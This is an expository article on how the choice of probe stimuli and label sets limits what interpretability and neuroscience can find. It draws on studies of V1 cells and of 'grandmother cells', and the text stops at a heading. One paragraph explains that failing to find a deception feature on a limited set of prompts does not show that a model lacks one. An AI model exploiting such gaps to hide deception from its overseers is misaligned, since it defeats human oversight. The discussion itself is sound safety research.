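# How the choice of probe stimuli biases which internal concepts interpretability can find

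## How can the choice of stimuli limit what is found?

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of simple numerical elements whose settings come from training on data rather than from a designer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what such a model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Much of its work follows a procedure that visual neuroscience has used since the 1950s. The investigator shows the system a series of inputs, records how its parts respond to each one, and infers from the pattern of responses what each part represents. Each of these inputs is called a probe stimulus, and the full set used in a study is its probe dataset.

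The procedure can reveal only responses that the chosen inputs elicit. An investigator who shows a cell only stripes will never learn that it responds to faces. Many methods can also report results only in terms of a fixed list of concepts, called the label set, which limits the findings further.

### Units, activations, features and concepts

A unit is a single measured neuron, either in a brain or in an artificial network. An artificial neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes on a number, its activation, that depends on the sum. For a neuron in a brain, the activation is a measurable quantity such as its rate of electrical impulses. "Activation" can also mean the response of a whole layer of units to one input, which is a long list of numbers.

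Researchers have every weight of an artificial network and can compute every activation exactly, but these numbers don't show what they represent. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat having this complete access without understanding the system as the central oddity of the field. Researchers therefore infer what a unit represents from its responses. If it is active for pictures of dogs and inactive for everything else, they take it to represent dogs.

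That inference covers only part of what "represent" usually means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, paraphrasing the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, require three things before a pattern of activations counts as representing a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and researchers must be able to make the model mistake an input for one with the property by swapping in activations from elsewhere. Observing responses only helps test the first condition. Testing the other two requires interventions inside the model, and researchers have to choose inputs for those experiments too.

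A feature is a property of the input that a system represents internally, whether or not humans have a word for it. A concept is a category that people already hold and can apply to new cases, such as "dog" or "red". Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features, all of them parts of the model: individual neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the word also refers to properties of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This is the sense that matters for what a stimulus can reveal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) nearly swap the two terms. For them, a concept is any reusable unit of information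 and may lack a natural human description, while a feature is a structure in the model that corresponds to a concept humans can interpret.

### What a probe dataset leaves open

A unit's activation on an input *x* is *f*(*x*), where *x* can be any member of the set *X* of all possible inputs. A probe dataset *S* is a small part of *X*, and an experiment measures *f* only on *S*. If another function *g* equals *f* on every input in *S*, a unit that computes *g* gives the same results as one that computes *f*. No analysis of those results can distinguish the two units, even though *f* and *g* may differ by any amount outside *S*.

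Suppose a unit responds with 0.3 to a horizontal bar, 0.1 to a vertical bar and 1.0 to a corner, where a horizontal and a vertical line meet. An investigator who shows only bars sees the 0.3 and the 0.1. A common way to express selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a unit responds to some stimuli than to others, is to divide the difference between two responses by their sum:

(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5

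The index is 0 when a unit responds equally to both stimuli and 1 when it responds to only one of them. Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021), in *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, use an index of this type for cells in the monkey brain and note that 0.33 means one response is twice as strong as the other. A value of 0.5 means it is three times as strong. The investigator therefore reports an orientation detector with respectable selectivity for horizontal lines.

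Then someone shows the corner, and the unit responds more than three times as strongly as it did to its best bar. The earlier measurement was correct, and the unit still responds three times as strongly to horizontal bars as to vertical ones. The mistake was in inferring from this what the unit detects. A detector that added up its responses to the lines in view would respond to the corner at 0.4, and tests with bars alone could not have shown whether the response would be 0.4 or 1.0. *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports real cells of this sort. Testing the corner still doesn't establish what the unit detects, because some untested curve or T-junction might produce a response of 2.0.

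In any science, a finite set of measurements can't fix a function over a huge domain, so researchers fill the gaps with assumptions. Physicists draw smooth curves through a handful of points, and investigators of units assume that similar inputs give similar activations, or that a unit does something simple. How much the gaps matter then depends on how well *S* covers *X* and on how good the assumptions are. Coverage is bound to be sparse. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ different images, roughly 10³⁰, whereas the full stimulus set of Tang and colleagues, a large one for a recording study, held 9,500. The assumptions are a harder problem because investigators tend to choose *S* with the same assumptions in mind, as when someone who expects line detectors shows lines and therefore finds line detectors.

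Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) showed in *Controversial stimuli* that models with similar accuracy can still disagree strongly on some images. They took nine models that read handwritten digits, a task on which very different designs score almost perfectly and therefore mostly agree. For each pair of models, they started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step until one model confidently classed it as, say, a 7 and the other as a 3. They obtained a 7-versus-3 image for every pair. Some of the images mean nothing to a human viewer, and nobody picking test images by hand would have included them. The experiment compared the outputs of whole models, but the same reasoning applies to single units.

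The kind of stimulus can matter as well as the number. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), photographs and pictures of synthetic objects distinguished between candidate models of a visual system better than textures and noise did. Some of this difference may be due to sample size, since the texture and noise collection had only 135 images and each of the others had 3,000 or more.

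Anyone who has an artificial network's weights can compute *f*(*x*) for any chosen input *x*, but computing it for every possible input would take too much computation. The same limit applies when *f* is not a single neuron. Units often respond to several things that look unrelated to people, and one feature can be spread over many units, so investigators frequently read a combination of activations instead. They may use a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a labelled concept from activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained without labels to break activations down into candidate features. Both methods produce numbers that depend on the input, and investigators know those numbers only for the inputs they have tried.

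### Three biases, and confounding

A study can miss a feature because its probe dataset never includes what drives the unit. The investigator who had only bars ran into this stimulus bias. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem on a larger scale in large language models. Investigators cannot feasibly search for concepts using all of the training data, so they use a dataset that is often much smaller, and any subset risks leaving out concepts that the model relies on.

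Label bias arises when the stimulus is present but the label set has no name for it. Suppose the investigator does show the corner, but the method has only two labels, "contains a horizontal line" and "contains a vertical line". Both apply to the corner. The average response to stimuli with the horizontal label is then (0.3 + 1.0)/2 = 0.65, against 0.1 for the stimulus without it. The figures for the vertical label are 0.55 and 0.3. The method therefore picks "horizontal", and adding the corner has increased that label's margin from 0.2 with bars alone to 0.55, even though the response to the corner should have refuted the description.

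In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) applies Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument to a method that matches the image regions where a unit is active against a fixed list of concepts. The argument is that the best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false, because the true one may not be in the set. Letting people look at the images and name the concept themselves only partly solves the problem. Räz notes that where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

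Studying only the units that respond well or are easy to measure also creates a reporting bias. Tang and colleagues identified 1,142 active cells in one monkey and 979 in another, then excluded those whose peak response fell below a threshold, which left 767 and 816. This was reasonable, since weak signals are noisy and leave a cell's real preference uncertain. But a cell that responds weakly to every stimulus shown may prefer one that was not in the set, and cells that never responded were not counted at all. With bars alone, the imaginary unit above has a peak response of 0.3, so a cut-off at 0.5 would exclude it from the study.

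*Representation biases* (2025) describes a possible "streetlight effect", in which researchers across a field concentrate on features that give strong, reliable signals and neglect others that may matter just as much to what the system does. Studying the easily detected features is still useful because they play a causal role in behaviour, but it leaves out an unknown amount.

Confounding can mislead even when the right stimulus is in *S* and the right word is in the label set. Two concepts are confounded when they always appear together in the probe dataset. A unit that detects one then has the same values on all of *S* as a unit that detects the other, so this is a special case of the argument about *f* and *g*. Golan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could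 learn to separate the two groups by traces that the camera leaves in the image, and on ordinary photographs it would look exactly like a network that recognizes animals. The corner has a confound too. It consists of two lines, so it may contain more light than a single bar, and the extra light could cause the extra response. A longer bar would test that. Stimuli that separate the two concepts are usually easy to make once someone suspects a confound.

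### Features with and without human names

Whether better stimuli or a longer label set would help depends on the kind of feature to be found. Let *M* be the set of features a model represents, *H* the set of concepts humans have, and *L* the label set, a subset of *H*.

The easiest case is a labelled concept, which is a feature in *L*. A suitable method can report it if the stimuli include it and do not confound it with something else. An unlabelled concept is in *H* but not in *L*, like the corner when the only labels were "horizontal" and "vertical". People have a word for it, but that word is missing from the method's list of labels, so adding it is enough, if someone thinks of it.

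Features in *M* but outside *H* are alien features, which means humans have no existing concept for them. People could learn some of these features. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point to work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Others may be impossible for humans to learn, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "Alien Concepts" only for this second group. They conjecture that few or none of these concepts are vital to how models behave and say that interpretability could hardly proceed otherwise, but they leave the arguments for and against to later work. The conjecture would be hard to refute by experiment, because a failed attempt to teach a feature might just be due to poor teaching.

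We can't tell from a label which case applies. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that people can describe a feature even if it isn't a concept they use in their own reasoning. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They suspect that it differs systematically from human sentiment, and that researchers, who like to find human concepts in machines, are slow to look for the differences.

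These limits affect safety checks on AI models. Suppose investigators run a model on a set of prompts, look for a unit that signals deception, and find none. The model may have no deception feature, but it is also possible that no prompt in the set elicited deception, that the model represents deception in a form no label fits, or that the relevant unit responded too weakly to make the list. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the simplified stand-ins for models that investigators often study. Finding no "deception circuit" in a stand-in does not show that the original lacks one, since the two may compute the same output differently. Their survey also lists verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most require examining a model's internals, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Searching a model's units on a limited set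 of prompts has the same weakness.

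## What did bars of light reveal about the visual cortex, and what did they miss?

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. These signals leave the retina through its ganglion cells and reach V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). In the 1950s, researchers knew that V1 contains an orderly map of the retina, but they had little idea what its cells did with the signals.

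David Hubel began recording from single V1 cells in cats at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. Some of the cats were asleep, so only diffuse light reached their retinas through their closed eyelids. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), Hubel recalls that diffuse light failed to stimulate V1 cells even when a cat was awake with its eyes open. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *David Hubel* (2024) reports that a German laboratory had also found many cells that did not respond to light filling the whole visual field, and that Hubel had no more success with a flashlight. Some of these cells did respond when he moved his hand in front of the cat. A researcher who tested only diffuse light could have concluded that many V1 cells have nothing to do with vision.

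### From spots to bars

In 1958 Hubel joined Torsten Wiesel in Stephen Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Kuffler had worked out the receptive fields of retinal ganglion cells. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field, and the pattern within it, that drives the cell. These fields were round, with a centre and a surrounding ring that had opposite effects. Light on both largely cancels out, so a small spot that just fills the centre has a stronger effect than diffuse light. Hubel and Wiesel planned to map V1 cells with the same kind of spots. They projected bright spots through holes in metal plates and made dark ones with a black dot glued to a glass slide.

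For about a month, the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded hardly responded. Then they found a cell that they could record for nine hours. The first three or four hours produced nothing, but the cell began firing rapidly as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

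Hubel and Wiesel had chosen stimuli that were known to work in the retina, and none of them was a line. It took them months to convince themselves that the cells' preference for particular orientations wasn't an optical artefact. Hubel thinks anyone would have been persuaded by the fact that neighbouring cells along one electrode track responded best to different orientations. A flaw in the optics should have affected them all in the same way.

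Hubel and Wiesel's first full paper was *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they reported on 303 cells from 40 cats and classed 233 of them as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field has side-by-side regions, separated by straight boundaries, where light either excites or inhibits the cell. A slit of light that exactly covers an excitatory strip produces a strong response, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakens the response greatly or abolishes it. Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict how a simple cell would respond to other shapes from a map of its receptive field made with spots of light.

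The other 70 cells were "complex". These also responded to lines of a particular orientation, but the line could lie anywhere in the receptive field. Small spots had little effect on them or gave mixed responses throughout the field, so a map made with spots predicted nothing useful. Hubel and Wiesel tried many shapes on one complex cell before they found that it responded to a horizontal slit. They later described "end-stopped" cells, perhaps 10 to 20% of cells in V1, which respond best to a line of limited length and less to a longer one.

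Hubel and Wiesel warned in their 1962 paper that new varieties of cell kept appearing and that their list of V1 cell types was probably far from complete. They had studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, without fully mapping each receptive field, and thought that some of these might turn out to be complex cells.

### The standard model

Other researchers later turned these descriptions into equations. Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a 2005 review, set out the model that became standard. It treats a simple cell as a linear filter followed by a threshold. The filter multiplies the brightness *x* of each point in the image by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

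*L* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The weights are positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. A cell can't fire at a negative rate, so the threshold turns any negative *L* into zero. Many versions of the model also square the positive values.

In an example image of three by three points, light counts as 1 and dark as 0. The cell's weights are 2 in the middle column and −1 in the outer columns. A vertical bar of light on the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A vertical bar on an outer column gives −3, which the threshold turns into 0. A horizontal bar covers one point in each column and gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. Light over the whole image gives 6 − 6 = 0, which would explain why diffuse light had no effect on so many cells. Hubel was struck by how precise this cancellation is in real simple cells, both for diffuse light and for lines at right angles to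 the best orientation.

A complex cell needs two filters. Both have the same orientation and the same spacing of light and dark stripes, but one is shifted sideways by a quarter of a cycle. The model squares the two outputs and adds them:

*R* = *L*₁² + *L*₂²

Suppose the stimulus is a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, at the cell's best orientation. As the grating slides sideways through an angle φ of its cycle, the first filter's output varies as *A* cos φ and the second's as *A* sin φ. The response is then *A*²(cos² φ + sin² φ), which equals *A*² at every position. Tilting the grating makes *A* smaller, so the response depends on the grating's orientation but not its position. Swapping light and dark flips the signs of both outputs, which doesn't change their squares. Real complex cells likewise respond to both light and dark bars.

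Fuller versions of the model also divide each cell's response by the combined activity of its neighbours, which helps explain why responses level off as contrast rises. The model fitted a broader theory in which V1 detects short lines and later areas combine them into corners, curves and eventually objects. Tang and colleagues note that this hierarchy inspired the deep convolutional networks used in machine learning.

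A linear filter would also need very few probe stimuli. If a cell adds up the weighted brightness of each pixel, one measurement per pixel determines all its weights. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, 100 measurements would predict the cell's response to every possible image. A threshold on the output complicates the measurements, but the principle is the same. These measurements are not enough if the cell combines its inputs in some other way, for example if its response to a corner is greater than the sum of its responses to the two lines that form it.

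The model had some successes. Carandini and colleagues report that maps of simple cells' receptive fields accurately predict the cells' preferred orientation and stripe spacing. Orientation selectivity also isn't an artefact of testing with bars. For complex cells in cats, filters derived from responses to natural images predicted the best orientation for gratings to within 3.6 degrees on average. In ferrets, a purely linear filter's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with one simple cell's responses to 500 photographs, although this was the best-predicted cell in its study.

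### The other 85%

The model's success on some cells and stimuli doesn't show how much of V1 it explains. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to estimate that fraction. They identified five problems with the evidence and took the figures for their estimate from two of them.

Their argument begins with biased sampling. An experimenter who lowers an electrode into the cortex and listens for activity tends to find cells that fire often. Estimates based on the brain's energy use suggest that the average rate in primate cortex is only about one impulse per second, yet many studies report background rates well above that. Olshausen's talk on the same argument, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, includes a plot of an exponential distribution of firing rates with a mean of one impulse per second. If an experimenter notices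 only the cells that fire faster than this mean, they miss 63% of the population, and the remaining cells average two impulses per second, twice the true average.

Olshausen estimated that experimenters missed 50 to 60% of V1 cells because they fire too rarely, 5 to 10% because their electrical signals are too small, and another 5 to 10% because they did not respond to the stimuli. These figures would leave 20 to 40% of cells, but the groups overlap, so he settled on 40% as a generous estimate of the share adequately sampled. Hubel and Wiesel partly guarded against this bias by continually showing moving and stationary shapes as they advanced the electrode, so that they would also find cells with no spontaneous activity, but they could still find only cells that responded to one of those shapes.

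Biased stimuli are a second problem, in addition to sampling. Spots, gratings and random noise are ideal for studying linear systems, and experimenters design other stimuli around what they expect a cell to do. Carandini and colleagues note in a review that responses to a restricted set of stimuli are not guaranteed to predict how a nonlinear system will respond to combinations of them.

Olshausen and Field also blamed biased theories. Researchers have more incentive to show where a theory fits than where it fails, and the pressure to tell a tidy story can hide messy data. Even the division into simple and complex cells might partly reflect the use of bars. Some experiments found a continuous range between the two types, and many cells were hard to classify.

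What surrounds a stimulus can also change a cell's response to it. Olshausen cites anatomical work showing that less than 5% of the excitatory input to layer 4 of V1, where most signals from the LGN arrive, comes from the LGN. Much of a cell's activity therefore depends on other cells in the cortex. Researchers can't test every possible surround, just as they can't test every possible image.

The last problem, which they called ecological deviance, is that the models do badly on scenes like those an animal normally sees. According to Olshausen's section of the review, models based on receptive fields typically explained 30 to 40% of the moment-to-moment variance in V1 responses to such scenes. The models missed some bursts of activity completely and predicted others that didn't happen, so rescaling their predictions would not have been enough. In the LGN, by contrast, a linear model predicted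 nearly every burst and mostly got only the size wrong.

If the model explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the 40% of cells that experimenters have sampled, it accounts for 12 to 16% of what V1 does (0.4 × 0.3 to 0.4 × 0.4), leaving roughly 85% unexplained.

The number is rough, partly because it counts every unsampled cell as completely unexplained. If those cells behaved like the sampled ones, the unexplained share would be 60 to 70%. The figure for variance also depends on how one treats noise, because cells respond differently each time they receive the same stimulus, and no model of the stimulus can predict those differences. In another section of the review, Jack Gallant writes that such models explain about 20% of the total variance, or about 40% of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

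The review's contributors disagreed about how worrying this was. David Tolhurst, who wrote its section on simple cells, saw no reason to think that the known departures from linearity meant dramatically different behaviour. In their joint conclusion, the contributors noted that nobody had yet combined many of the known nonlinear effects in one model of V1 and tested it on complex films. Some of the missing variance might therefore have come from mechanisms that researchers had already discovered but left out of their models.

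Later work supports the concern about quiet cells. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) trained a deep network to predict how 355 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys responded to natural images. After correction for noise, the average correlation between predicted and actual firing rates was 0.556 for all neurons and 0.69 for those that fired more than five times per second. A study that kept only the active cells would therefore have reported a better result. The network may predict quiet cells less well because they give it less activity to learn from, even if they are not a different kind of cell.

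### What thousands of patterns revealed

Tang and colleagues addressed biased sampling and biased stimuli in the same experiment. They used a virus to give neurons the gene for a protein that glows more brightly as calcium enters an active cell, then recorded the glow with a two-photon microscope. This let them watch hundreds of cells at once, including many that an electrode would have trouble isolating. They imaged a square of V1 less than a millimetre wide in each of two awake macaques while the animals kept their eyes on a small dot.

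Of the 9,500 stimuli in the full set, 1,600 were bars, edges and gratings, and the rest were more complex patterns, such as corners, curves and crosses. All of them came from 138 basic patterns, which the team rotated in steps of 22.5 degrees and showed at five positions. They repeated each stimulus at least five times, which took eight daily sessions of about 6,000 trials in the first monkey.

The researchers counted a cell as a complex-pattern cell only if it responded at least twice as strongly to its best complex pattern as to any bar, edge or grating. About half of the cells met this standard. The rest counted as ordinary orientation cells, even if they responded more strongly to a curve than to any oriented stimulus.

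| | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli shown | 9,500 | 4,605 |
| Cells classified | 765 | 816 |
| Cells preferring complex patterns | 44% | 51% |
| Curvature cells | 57 | 53 |
| Response to best curve, relative to best oriented stimulus | 4.3 times | 4.7 times |
| Corner cells | 77 | 93 |
| Response to best corner, relative to best oriented stimulus | 3.2 times | 3.5 times |

Over 70% of the complex-pattern cells also showed statistically significant orientation tuning. When Tang and colleagues compared only the responses to simple stimuli, these cells had much the same range of orientation tuning and end-stopping as the ordinary orientation cells, and both groups resembled the cells in earlier electrode studies. An investigator using only bars and gratings would have had no reason to separate the two groups.

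Cell 926 in the first monkey shows how this happens. It responded weakly or moderately to straight edges, clearly preferred some orientations, and was end-stopped. By the usual criteria it was a normal V1 cell. But it responded much more strongly to the smooth, curved edge of a black disc, and a tiny bump or dent at the critical point on the curve almost eliminated the response. A preference for curves may appear as end-stopping when all the stimuli are straight, because a short bar can match part of a curve and a long one can't. Researchers had suggested decades earlier that end-stopped cells help to compute curvature. But end-stopping alone doesn't explain the new results, because the curvature cells responded only weakly even to short bars.

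Another cell, number 1,075, responded best to a sharp corner. Changing the angle of either side weakened its response, as did removing the tip or the base, so the cell was not simply responding to one of the lines. Other cells were almost silent unless the right pattern appeared, so an experimenter using bars would probably have missed them rather than misdescribed them.

Noise could distort this comparison, because the highest of 7,900 noisy measurements will tend to exceed the highest of 1,600 even if a cell has no preference. But noise is unlikely to produce average differences of three or four times, and more than 92% of the imaged cells passed a test of whether their strong responses recurred when the same stimulus was repeated. Rotating the patterns in steps of 22.5 degrees might also have missed a cell's best orientation, which would matter if the cell were as finely tuned as those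 Hubel and Wiesel described, so the team also showed both monkeys bars in steps of 7.5 degrees.

The size of these differences matters more than the exact percentages, which depend on the rule the investigators used to classify cells. About 80% of the cells they classed as ordinary orientation cells also had significant curvature tuning, and a looser rule would have moved some of them into the other group.

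The earlier finding that these cells respond more to some orientations than to others is still true, and bars were a large improvement on the spots and diffuse light used before them. Simple stimuli also let researchers test one property at a time. Carandini and colleagues give the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out the equations of the nerve impulse by holding a cell's voltage fixed, and probably would not have found them using realistic signals. The error was assuming that a cell's strongest response to a bar was the strongest it could give.

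Tang and colleagues imaged cells only 0.16 to 0.18 millimetres below the surface, in the superficial layers of V1. According to Hubel, simple cells in monkeys probably lie mainly in the layers just above the deeper zone where most LGN signals arrive. The 44% and 51% figures therefore can't represent all of V1, and they might be lower in layers with more simple cells. In the second monkey, the team lost precise track of some neurons after four days, so they tested only the 4,605 stimuli, with rotations in steps of 45 degrees. The main results still agreed with those from the first monkey.

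Researchers also designed every pattern in the set, and they included the composite patterns partly because these had driven cells well in pilot experiments. The set may therefore still lack the pattern a given cell prefers. Some investigators have since generated images tailored to individual neurons, while others, including Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon, have defended designed stimuli because they give experimenters control.

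## What would show that a cell stands for a single concept?

Some cells in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region critical for memory, respond to pictures of one famous person and to none of the other pictures in the experiment. Such a cell stands for that person only if it responds to them in any photograph, and perhaps to their name as well, and to nothing else. Investigators can test whether the response is invariant by showing a few more photographs of the person. Testing whether it is exclusive is much harder, because the cell might also respond to something they did not show.

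### The grandmother cell

The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin invented the grandmother cell around 1969 in a joke for his students at MIT. In his story, a neurosurgeon removes several thousand "mother cells" from a patient's brain, which erases the patient's concept of his mother. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. The term came to mean a neuron that responds only to one person or thing, and textbooks mostly used the idea as an example of a theory that had to be wrong.

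The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a very similar idea in 1967. He thought the hierarchy that begins with Hubel and Wiesel's cells for lines might continue up to cells for whole familiar things, such as a face. He called these cells "gnostic units". He also cited people who lose the ability to recognize certain things after brain damage. Neither he nor Lettvin thought that each concept had only one cell.

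The main alternative is a distributed code, in which each cell responds to many things and only the pattern across cells identifies any of them. Suppose one cell responds to faces A and B, and another to faces B and C. If both are active, the face is B, but neither cell's activity is enough to identify it alone.

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described cells that looked much more like Konorski's. Their patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. A neuron in one patient's hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. A neuron in another patient responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name.

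The experiments began with a screening session, which used many unrelated pictures to find ones that made a cell respond. A testing session then used many different pictures of the people and objects shown in those ones. According to Collins and Jin's *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the screening sessions used an average of 94 pictures and recorded 993 units in eight patients. Of those units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to exactly one.

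The testing sessions provide good evidence of invariance, but they can't be used to estimate how often a cell responds. Collins and Jin imagine three perfect grandmother cells, for Brad Pitt, Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry. If the testing session consists of equal numbers of pictures of these three people, each cell responds to a third of the pictures, even though it would respond to almost nothing in a broader set.

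In an experiment the next day, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. A neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda. If investigators may broaden the concept to "the blonde women in *Friends*" or "Jedi" whenever a cell responds to something new, almost no result would count against the theory that each cell stands for a single concept.

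### Estimating how many concepts a cell has

Investigators can't show a patient every concept the patient knows, but they can estimate a cell's sparseness, the fraction of stimuli it responds to. Waydo, Kraskov, Quian Quiroga and colleagues did this in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006) for 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. On average, they recorded 42 units and showed 88 pictures per session.

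They counted a response only if a unit fired at least two impulses between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, and if its activity was at least five standard deviations above its usual level. They then assumed that every unit has the same sparseness *a* and responds independently to each picture. The probability that a unit responds to *s* out of *S* pictures is then

P(*s* | *a*) = [*S*! / (*s*! (*S* − *s*)!)] × *a*ˢ × (1 − *a*)ˢ′, where *s*′ = *S* − *s*

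Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value of *a* given the responses. Waydo and colleagues started by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a unit that responds to one picture in 100, the resulting curve peaks at 1% and has a long tail towards higher values. They extended the method to whole sessions to account for units that never responded, and averaged the 34 curves.

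The average curve peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. Lowering the threshold for a response to three standard deviations raised the mean to 1.2%. The researchers concluded that the true value was probably between 0.2% and 1%.

If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell that responds to 0.54% of them still responds to 54 to 162 concepts, which Waydo and colleagues round to 50 to 150. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, a typical picture activates about five million of them.

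A cell with this many concepts would still usually look like a grandmother cell, or like nothing at all. The probability that it stays silent through 88 pictures is

(1 − 0.0054)⁸⁸ ≈ 0.62

The other 38% of cells respond to something, which is about 16 of the 42 units in an average session. The probability that a cell responds to exactly one picture is

88 × 0.0054 × (1 − 0.0054)⁸⁷ ≈ 0.30

This gives between 12 and 13 units per session. Nearly 80% of the responsive units would therefore respond to only one picture, even though each had 50 or more concepts. Both theories predict a response to one picture out of 88.

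However, the recordings did not match this calculation very well. On average, only 7.9 units responded per session, half the predicted number. The number of pictures that made at least one unit respond was much closer, at 16.4 against a prediction of 17.9. Waydo and colleagues thought their model agreed very well with the data, given how much both numbers varied between sessions. Collins and Jin calculated that a sparseness of 0.23% would predict about the right number of responsive units, 7.7, but only 8.1 effective pictures. No single sparseness value fits both numbers, because fewer units responded than the model predicted, and each of them responded to more pictures.

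### Silent cells

Collins and Jin concluded that the mistake was to assume that every cell had the same sparseness. They returned to the 2005 recordings, where 81 units had responded to two or more pictures, an average of 4.1 pictures each. Cells that respond to about 4% of pictures would produce this average. A group of such cells should include only about 8 that responded to exactly one picture, but the recordings had 51. The other 43 probably belonged to a second group of cells that respond much more rarely.

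An electrode often can't separate the impulses of neighbouring neurons, so Collins and Jin estimated that the 993 units contained about 2,000 neurons. At 94 pictures per neuron, that makes about 188,000 chances to respond. There were 43 responses, which is one in about 4,400 chances, or 0.023%. If each of these rarely active cells stood for one concept, and every concept had equally many cells, the patients would have had roughly 4,400 concepts. People know far more concepts than that, so the figure seems too low.

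Collins and Jin then added the neurons that the electrodes never detected. An electrode has 120 to 140 neurons within range but usually yields only one to five units. They estimated that 30 times as many neurons were in range as the recordings had detected. The same 43 responses then come from 30 times as many cells, which raises the estimate to more than 100,000 concepts, enough for each cell to have only one.

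The figure of 100,000 depends almost entirely on the undetected neurons, though the evidence for two groups does not. The figure assumes that these neurons are silent because their concept didn't appear. If they have some other function that no picture would reveal, as they might, multiplying by 30 is a mistake. Waydo and colleagues had also warned that silent neurons could make the true sparseness considerably lower than their estimate, but that recorded units with no role in recognizing objects would bias the estimate in the other direction. When they left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

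Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the idea of two groups on newer recordings, which reported how many units responded to each number of pictures. In the hippocampus, there were 1,194 units and an average of 97 pictures. The best fit with one group gave every unit a sparseness of 0.26%. The best fit with two groups gave 94% of units a sparseness of 0.1% and the other 6% a sparseness of 2.6%. These values lead to the following predictions:

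| Pictures that a unit responded to | Units observed | Predicted with one group | Predicted with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

With one group, the model predicts twice as many units with a single response as were observed, and almost none of the units with three or more. The two-group model fits much better, by far more than its two extra parameters would explain. It also fits well in the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input, but less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex, so two groups may be too simple a description for some regions.

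When Magyar and Collins allowed for units that contain two neurons, the sparseness of the larger group in the hippocampus fell to 0.06%. At that level, each cell would respond to 6 to 18 concepts if a person knows 10,000 to 30,000. But they considered 10,000 to 30,000 much too low, because people remember individual events and thousands of pictures as well as kinds of object. If a person knows a million concepts, each cell would respond to about 600.

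This still doesn't mean that each cell stands for 600 concepts, because one picture can bring several to mind. Magyar and Collins write the relationship as

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

The cell stands for 600 concepts if a picture of Jennifer Aniston activates only the concept of her, but only 6 if the picture also activates memories of 99 episodes and people connected with her. The cell that responded to Aniston and Kudrow might even have stood for the memory of one scene with both of them. Magyar and Collins concluded that the measured sparseness was still too high for a code with strictly one concept per cell, but accepted that undetected neurons could lower it substantially.

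The estimates therefore range from one concept per cell to hundreds, mostly because they make different assumptions about silent neurons and about how many concepts a person has. The recordings support the more limited conclusion that most cells in the hippocampus respond to far less than one picture per session on average, and that the few that respond to several are not typical.

### The effect of familiar pictures

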